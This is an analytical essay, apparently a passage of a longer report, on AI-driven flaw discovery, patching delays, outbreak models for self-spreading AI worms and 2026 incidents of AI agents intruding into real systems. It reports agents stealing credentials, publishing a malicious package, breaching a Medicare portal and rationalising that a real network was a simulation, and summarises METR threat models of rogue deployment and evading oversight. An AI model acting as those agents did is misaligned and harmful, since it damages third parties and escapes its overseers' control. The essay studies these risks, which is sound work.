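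Older records show a slow decline in reported flaws. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that the OpenBSD operating system was running out of flaws. A 2006 analysis with more data confirmed this but found that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* also found a slow decline in Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. But fewer reports don't mean that the remaining flaws are harmless, since the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was present throughout the decline there.

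### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers matters more than how many flaws exist. If both sides tend to notice the same mistakes, fixing a few hundred can remove most of an attacker's options, even in a program with thousands.

Before AI, the overlap seemed to be small. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. They found that a zero-day survived for 6.9 years on average between first discovery and public disclosure, and that outsiders found only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a given year. Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a mailing-list summary of the study, adds that a quarter of the zero-days lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter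 lasted more than 9.5.

An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* disputed RAND's average, saying it was closer to one year. But if RAND's figures were right, someone who kept a flaw secret could expect to keep using it for years, and defenders would rarely find it.

Overlap also gives a way to estimate how many flaws there are. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

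N ≈ a·b/m

Two searches that find 100 flaws each and share 50 suggest a total of 200. If they share only two, the estimate is 5,000.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) provides the figures needed to apply the formula to AI. The researchers ran 24 model configurations twice each on the same code. Depending on the configuration, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. By the formula, a single run finds roughly half to nine-tenths of the flaws that the same configuration could find with unlimited runs. The true share is probably lower, because some flaws are much harder to find than others and may turn up in neither run.

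Different models also found many of the same flaws. All the runs together found 265 confirmed security flaws, and only 38 of these (14%) were found by just one model. The best model found 160, or 60%. In Echo's trial, by contrast, most findings were unique to one of the three models. Part of the difference must be that a second model is more likely to find the same flaw when many more models are looking.

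Luck plays a large part in which flaws a search finds. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could rediscover real flaws that AI had already found. In 62% of the cases where a model succeeded, it did so in only some of four identical attempts. The models could rediscover most flaws in JavaScript and PHP applications, but had more trouble with large infrastructure programs written in C.

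The security company Snyk saw a similar split between flaws that are easy to find and flaws found by luck. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of those 161 may be false alarms, and Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference.

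These rates suggest that AI has made rediscovery much more common, although they are not directly comparable with RAND's 5.7%, which came from separate groups working in secret on whatever software interested them. The two companies that independently found the same critical flaws in PHP are a real example. Rediscovery helps defenders who fix the flaws they find, but it makes waiting more dangerous because somebody else may soon find the same flaws.

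In the outbreak model, defenders lower the re-exposure rate, ω, by finding flaws earlier. If they have already fixed a share *p* of the flaws that an agent finds, and owners have installed the fixes, ω falls to ω(1 − p). In the worked example, where ω was 0.05, the worm settled at 12% of machines. That level would barely change if *p* were 5.7%. It would fall to about 3% if *p* were 60%, and the worm would die out if *p* were above 75%.

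### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Mozilla has published more about this than most software makers, and has used leading models to search Firefox for flaws since February 2026. A first round with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws, and Mythos Preview later found 271. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, but that it liked the trend.

Defenders were still finding flaws in the autumn. Arghire (2026) counted 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, released in late October, in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. About a week later, OpenAI announced that another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

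The figures of 271 and then 167 don't establish that the supply of flaws is declining. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now releases versions more often and publishes a separate advisory for each flaw, where it used to group many together. They warn that counts of catalogued vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security.

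The 81 new flaws are also ambiguous evidence about whether the supply is running down. Each round used a different or stronger model, so earlier models may have been unable to find the later flaws, and some of those flaws may be in new code. A better test would run one model on one frozen version of the code until it stopped finding flaws.

The closest thing to that test is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which gave seven models a fixed budget to search the core of Windows for flaws. The best model found 51 distinct flaws in the first million tokens of each search, at a cost of about $1,500, and 116 by three million. It found about a third fewer per million tokens after the first million, which suggests that it had used up some of the easy flaws but was far from running out of flaws to find.

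The three open-weight models found only 13 to 19 flaws each. Defenders with early access to the strongest models may therefore have a head start over a worm that has to carry its own model. That head start will vary, because GLM-5.3, the best model in the harness study, is open-weight.

When a search stops finding flaws, the tool may be at fault. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined the code of several search tools and found ways they lose results without warning. One tool ignores a flaw that comes back after somebody marks it as fixed. Another has an optional limit that makes it skip the code it ranks least important.

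### Three delays before a machine is safe

Finding a flaw protects a machine only after someone writes a patch and the machine's owner installs it. AI has sped up these steps by very different amounts.

| Delay | Before | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Often years | Hours to days for many flaws, at $11 each for the cheapest model in the Windows study |
| Writing the patch | Days to months | Under an hour in DARPA's contest, but makers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported |
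| Installing the patch | Weeks to years | Days for some browsers, but still slow for many other machines |

Writing patches depends partly on having enough staff, which Mozilla had and many volunteer projects lack. AI can draft patches, and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes with the 81 flaws it reported, but someone still has to check that a patch removes the cause and doesn't break anything else.

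A finished patch may then wait for the next update. RAND found in a later report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. If updates are evenly spaced and a patch is finished at a random moment, the average wait is 10 days for phones and 89 days for industrial control systems.

Some software also passes through several organisations before it reaches users. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "patching"* describes a Linux flaw that the kernel's developers fixed on 1 April 2026. On 29 April, a security firm published the flaw and a working exploit while the organisations that package Linux for users were still sending out the fixed version.

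AI has done least to shorten the time it takes to install patches. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their instances of flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that about 8% remained unfixed after a year. Since then, AI has found a large number of flaws, so the same staff have many more patches to install.

Fixing half in 55 days is a patching rate, μ, of about 1.3% a day, a quarter of the 5% in the worked example. At Verizon's rate, the worm in that example would need a new way into the average protected machine about every 10 months instead of every 80 days. A steady rate would leave only 1% unfixed after a year, so the 8% left unfixed suggests that people seldom patch some machines.

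Machines that never get patches, such as those in the Mozi botnet, limit what patching can do. In the worked example, a worm persists if more than a fifth of all machines are vulnerable, so if that many could never be patched, it would survive however quickly everyone else updated. For a worm that spreads as fast as Code Red, with the same clean-up rate, about 0.5% of machines would be enough.

Suppose the dental surgery's printer is too old for its manufacturer to support. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw in newer models, the fix may reveal a flaw that the old printer will always have. Ablon and Bogart call such flaws zombies because they are dead in the latest version but still usable in older ones. The surgery can replace the printer or cut it off from the server, but making flaws easier to find won't make the old one safer.

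### How a patch can help an attacker

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the mistake was. Attackers have done this for decades, but it used to take skill and time.

Suppose 1,000 surgeries use the booking software and no attacker knows about the mistake in it. On Monday the company publishes a patch, and each day 5% of the surgeries that still need it install it. An attacker who studies the patch has a working exploit by Wednesday, when about 900 surgeries are still vulnerable. About 215 are still vulnerable after a month and 10 after three months. At the rate Verizon measured, nearly 700 would still be vulnerable after a month.

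For those first weeks, the patch has made the surgeries less safe from this attacker. But if the company had kept quiet, anyone who found the mistake independently could have attacked all 1,000, perhaps for years. The case for publishing gets stronger as such rediscovery becomes more common.

The danger is already practical. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, report that the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced a working attack on each of six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing per release. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on building a realistic test environment. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The Firefox attacks needed somebody to visit a harmful page, so a worm couldn't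 use them to spread by itself. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

Mozilla responded by shortening the gap, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language report, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. It now updates Firefox weekly and has gone back to keeping the tests that accompany a fix secret until the patch is out, because they can show attackers how the flaw works. It also plans to stagger its fixes so that they don't reveal a flaw inside the browser's sandbox and a way out of the sandbox at the same time, but it hasn't said when this will start.

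### Who gains, and when?

Mozilla expects defenders to win "decisively" in the end. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, also thinks AI favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in attacks over the coming months. That warning doesn't contradict Mozilla's prediction, which is about the eventual outcome.

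An older argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson helps show how both could be right. Anderson reasoned that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, because the attacker needs only one and the defender has to find that same one. As an illustration, suppose a program has 10,000 equally hard flaws and the defender searches 1,000 times as much as the attacker. At first the attacker finds one flaw and the defender finds about 950. Now suppose AI multiplies both sides' searching by the same factor, every fix is installed immediately, and no new code is added.

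| Increase in searching on both sides | Flaws the attacker finds | Share that the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 30 times | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 100 | Under 0.01% | Almost none |

The attacker gains at first, because searching ten times as much finds ten times as many flaws, and the defender has still missed over a third of them. The defender wins later by using up the supply of flaws. Nobody knows which row describes the software of late 2026, and the answer surely differs between programs. Firefox is probably further down the table than the software in the surgery's printer.

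Mozilla acknowledges that the near term can feel terrifying, but says makers should search for flaws now, while they have better models than most attackers. Antipov reports Mozilla's view that early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The Epoch AI experiments suggest a problem with this approach, because a weaker open-weight model could use the resulting fixes. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know how this changes the overall balance, but they expect the problem to get worse and urge makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

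New code is a problem for the long-run prediction because it adds flaws after the old ones are fixed. Mozilla's answer is to check each change with AI before releasing it. This could work well for a company with staff and its own system for finding flaws. It seems less likely to work for a volunteer project or for a manufacturer that stopped updating its device years ago.

A worm persists if the ratio of re-exposure to patching, ω/μ, is high enough. In the worked example, the threshold is a quarter. AI raises ω when it helps an agent find flaws or work them out from published fixes. It raises μ when it helps people write and install patches sooner, and it lowers ω when it helps software makers remove flaws before the agent looks for them. For now, AI speeds up searching much more than installing, so the ratio has probably risen on machines that people update slowly, which favours the attacker.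 It may have fallen for a browser that updates itself every week.

An outbreak could grow even if the ratio of the two rates stayed constant. If AI doubled both rates from 0.05 to 0.1, the share of infected machines would settle at 20% instead of 12%. People would still take five days on average to clean an infected machine, but cleaned machines would become vulnerable again twice as fast.

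## Is a human intruder a better comparison than a worm?

A human intruder is a better comparison than a worm for how an adaptive agent gets into a machine, but not for how it spreads afterward. Ransomware crews and state hacking groups already pick a target, look around, and try something else when the first attempt fails, as the agent at the dental surgery does. Some of them have zero-days, and patching one flaw never stopped them either. But unlike a worm or an agent, a crew can't start a copy of itself on every machine it breaks into.

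Human intruders have done a great deal of damage without causing society to collapse. That is reassuring about an AI agent only if the things that limited those intruders would also limit the agent.

### What has limited human intruders

Skilled labour has probably been the main limit on human intruders. Breaking into a well-run network used to take experts days or weeks, so attackers saved that effort for profitable targets, such as a hospital group rather than a dental surgery. An agent removes most of this limit because an attacker can start another copy in minutes, much faster than training another expert.

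The need for money limits what criminals do. They have to pay for servers and helpers, and they want an income, so they need victims who can still pay. A self-spreading agent on stolen hardware has no such expenses, and it would spare its victims only if its author had designed it to.

An agent that had to rent its computers would need an income. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered such agents in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), including ones that earn money through scams. It saw no decisive barrier to these agents becoming numerous once models were capable enough. Such agents still seemed some way off in spring 2026. Wiblin (2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

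Fear of arrest can deter an agent's author only before the release. An arrest after that may stop new versions but won't remove the copies already running. Arresting a human crew can also stop the attacks it has under way, though not always for long. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to get into networks, and arrested some of the people involved. Emotet was spreading again within a year. State hackers worry less about the police because their own governments protect them.

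Spies who break into networks worry about being noticed, because every extra machine they infect is another chance of discovery. A group that wants to read a ministry's email for years will therefore leave most of the ministry's computers alone. A self-spreading agent instead keeps infecting more machines, so defenders who are watching should find it sooner.

### Scale and tailoring

Guan and colleagues argue that attackers used to face a trade-off. Experts could tailor an attack to one target at great expense, while a worm could reach huge numbers of machines, but only those with the flaws it was built to exploit. They claim an AI worm ends this trade-off because it works out an attack for each target without human help. It also runs on hijacked computers, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

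The results are fairly good evidence for the claim about tailoring, since the worm got into machines with many different weaknesses. But it failed more often than a good human intruder could get away with, even though every machine had a weakness.

The claim about scale has much less support. The network had 33 machines, and the worm took about five days to reach half of them. Even when an infection costs the attacker no money, it uses computing power that the worm must first steal.

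The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would slow a worm down:

1. The 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, or two each if they all ran at once.
2. Each run took over about three machines a day at first, so one GPU supported about 1.5 new copies a day.
3. Five of the 33 machines (15%) were meant to have a GPU, and installing the model on such a machine worked 69% of the time.
4. Each GPU would therefore gain the worm about 1.5 × 0.15 × 0.69 ≈ 0.16 more GPUs a day.

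At that rate, the worm's computing power would double about every four and a half days. If only 1% of machines had a suitable GPU, doubling would take more than two months. Code Red doubled in under an hour at first, because every server it infected could attack others at full speed.

The estimate could easily be several times too low. Some of the GPUs may have been idle part of the time, a more efficient model would need fewer of them, and stolen keys to commercial models would also help. But the worm still needs computing power to tailor its attacks, which used to take experts' time.

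Attackers can tailor attacks to many targets without a worm. The criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours by directing AI agents from their own accounts. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168, which anyone expecting a ransom could easily afford.

The trade-off is weakening because agents make attacks easier to tailor, whether or not they spread by themselves. Spreading adds free computing power and leaves no single point where the attack can be shut down, but the attacker gives up control. A crew that has to negotiate with each victim has little reason to accept that loss of control, though somebody who only wants disruption might.

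A state might also find it useful. Guan and colleagues suggest that a worm could spread widely but act only against chosen targets. Stuxnet already worked roughly this way, but it took months of expert labour.

### Does the expectation of limited damage survive?

Boudry based his optimism on computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades. That record is weaker evidence if an adaptive agent breaks in more like a person does, but an optimist can point to human intruders instead. People with zero-days, patience and government budgets have also attacked networks for decades without causing a catastrophe, so an attacker's ability to adapt is not enough to cause one.

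This version has a weakness that Boudry's did not. The record of human intrusions partly reflects scarcity and restraint, because few people had the skill, and most who did wanted money or secrets. Agents make the skill common, and how much restraint remains would depend on who released the agent or, after an accident, on how its developers had trained it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limited damage for different reasons, which concern the world around the AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that capability is not the same as power, that people can control how much power AI systems get, and that AI helps defenders as well as attackers. If they are right, damage could stay limited even with much better models, provided that defenders keep up. That seems more likely for a browser that updates every week than for the surgery's old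 printer.

METR's more recent work points to the agents' own shortcomings. In a report published in May 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge and pursue goals it did not set. According to Wiblin's summary, agents at all four companies could start a small rogue deployment, but they would struggle to expand it, hide it from an investigation or survive an attempt to shut it down.

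A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model. He estimated that such a model would be caught within days, or weeks at most, and could do no serious damage in that time. He also gave Anthropic's best models 16 good and 16 bad plans for evading oversight, and the models could hardly tell the good plans from the bad ones.

Wiblin explains that agents do best when they can try something, see at once whether it worked, and try again. Breaking into a machine often allows this, but staying hidden doesn't, because the first mistake may expose the agent. The agents would not need a hostile goal to start a rogue deployment. He thinks the most likely motive in 2026 was getting extra computing power to finish an assigned task.

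In *Personality self-replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax takes a view closer to Boudry's. Eggsyntax expects agents that copy themselves as a few small text files to cause roughly the same kind of harm as viruses, such as fraud, spam and stolen computing power, which would be costly but not a threat to civilisation. However, selection among the copies could quickly make the problem worse, and eggsyntax expects the danger to grow as the underlying models improve.

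None of these writers expects the agents of 2026 to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how long that expectation will hold. Better models may change little if institutions and defenders are what limit the damage. But if the main limit is that agents make foolish mistakes, the expectation holds only until agents stop making them, and AI companies are working hard to fix them.

### What happened in the 2026 incidents

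Several agents broke into real systems in 2026 without anyone intending it, which gives the optimistic argument a small test. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

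The Medicare case began with a more ordinary request, when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then, on 19 June, broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another.

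| Agent | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took login details from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Apparently only the end of each run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to get further in | The package registry removed the package after about an hour |
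| An Anthropic research model | Broke into one company's web application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| OpenAI's agent | Read non-public Medicare files and left a small test file on the server | Apparently only the end of its task |

The harm was small in every case, as the optimistic argument predicts. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government had found no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network when it announced the breach. That was an early finding, and on the same day *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might be affected.

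Defenders deserve little of the credit, though. The registry's automatic check was the only outside defence that stopped anything, and by then the package had already run on other people's machines. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and told Australia on 10 September, after 83 days. Nobody read its email for almost 36 hours, far longer than the Toronto worm needed to take over half of its network.

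The damage stayed small mainly because each agent had the narrow task of finding particular information. None of the Claude models copied itself anywhere. These cases show that an agent can break in without causing a disaster, but not that anyone would have stopped it from spreading.

Everyday obstacles slowed one of the agents, Mythos 5. It needed an account to publish its package, and it tried to raise money for a phone number to register with. It couldn't raise the money, but it found a way to register without a phone number.

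Only the research model, the newest of the three, ended its incident by its own judgement. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company but carried on each time. Mythos 5 realised early that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Better judgement in models would mainly help with accidents, since someone who releases an agent on purpose can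 choose an open-weight model and remove its inhibitions.

The incidents also provide evidence about learning from failure, the last step in the optimistic argument. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, which is how the learning is supposed to work. But its first search missed some test runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic checked those, it found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that further analysis turned up no others as serious. OpenAI was slow as well, taking months to discover and disclose two incidents that it rated "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

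### Why contained incidents say little about stronger agents

The four Claude incidents, the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face break-in were all contained, but six incidents are too few to rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. If each such incident had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, all six would still end without one 53% of the time.

Even that calculation depends on the next agent being like the last. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over the Zero Energy network, but within months GPT-6 Astra took it over in every completed run. We can therefore learn little about a more capable agent from an incident that ended harmlessly because the agent got stuck.

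Self-spreading agents add a further problem, because their outbreaks can stay small until shortly before they become very large. Let *R* be the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches this many machines on average:

1/(1 − R)

This comes to 2 machines if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, as in the earlier model, an established outbreak keeps growing. An agent with an *R* of 0.9 would exceed 1 if its attacks succeeded an eighth more often. The Toronto worm failed often enough that a better model could succeed much more often. The next model could get past defences that had kept a series of outbreaks to ten machines, so those outbreaks would not prove that the defences work.

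Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their known incidents by searching their own records of what the agents had done, often long afterward. Nobody would have such records for a worm-like agent running on stolen computers, so its victims would have to notice it themselves.
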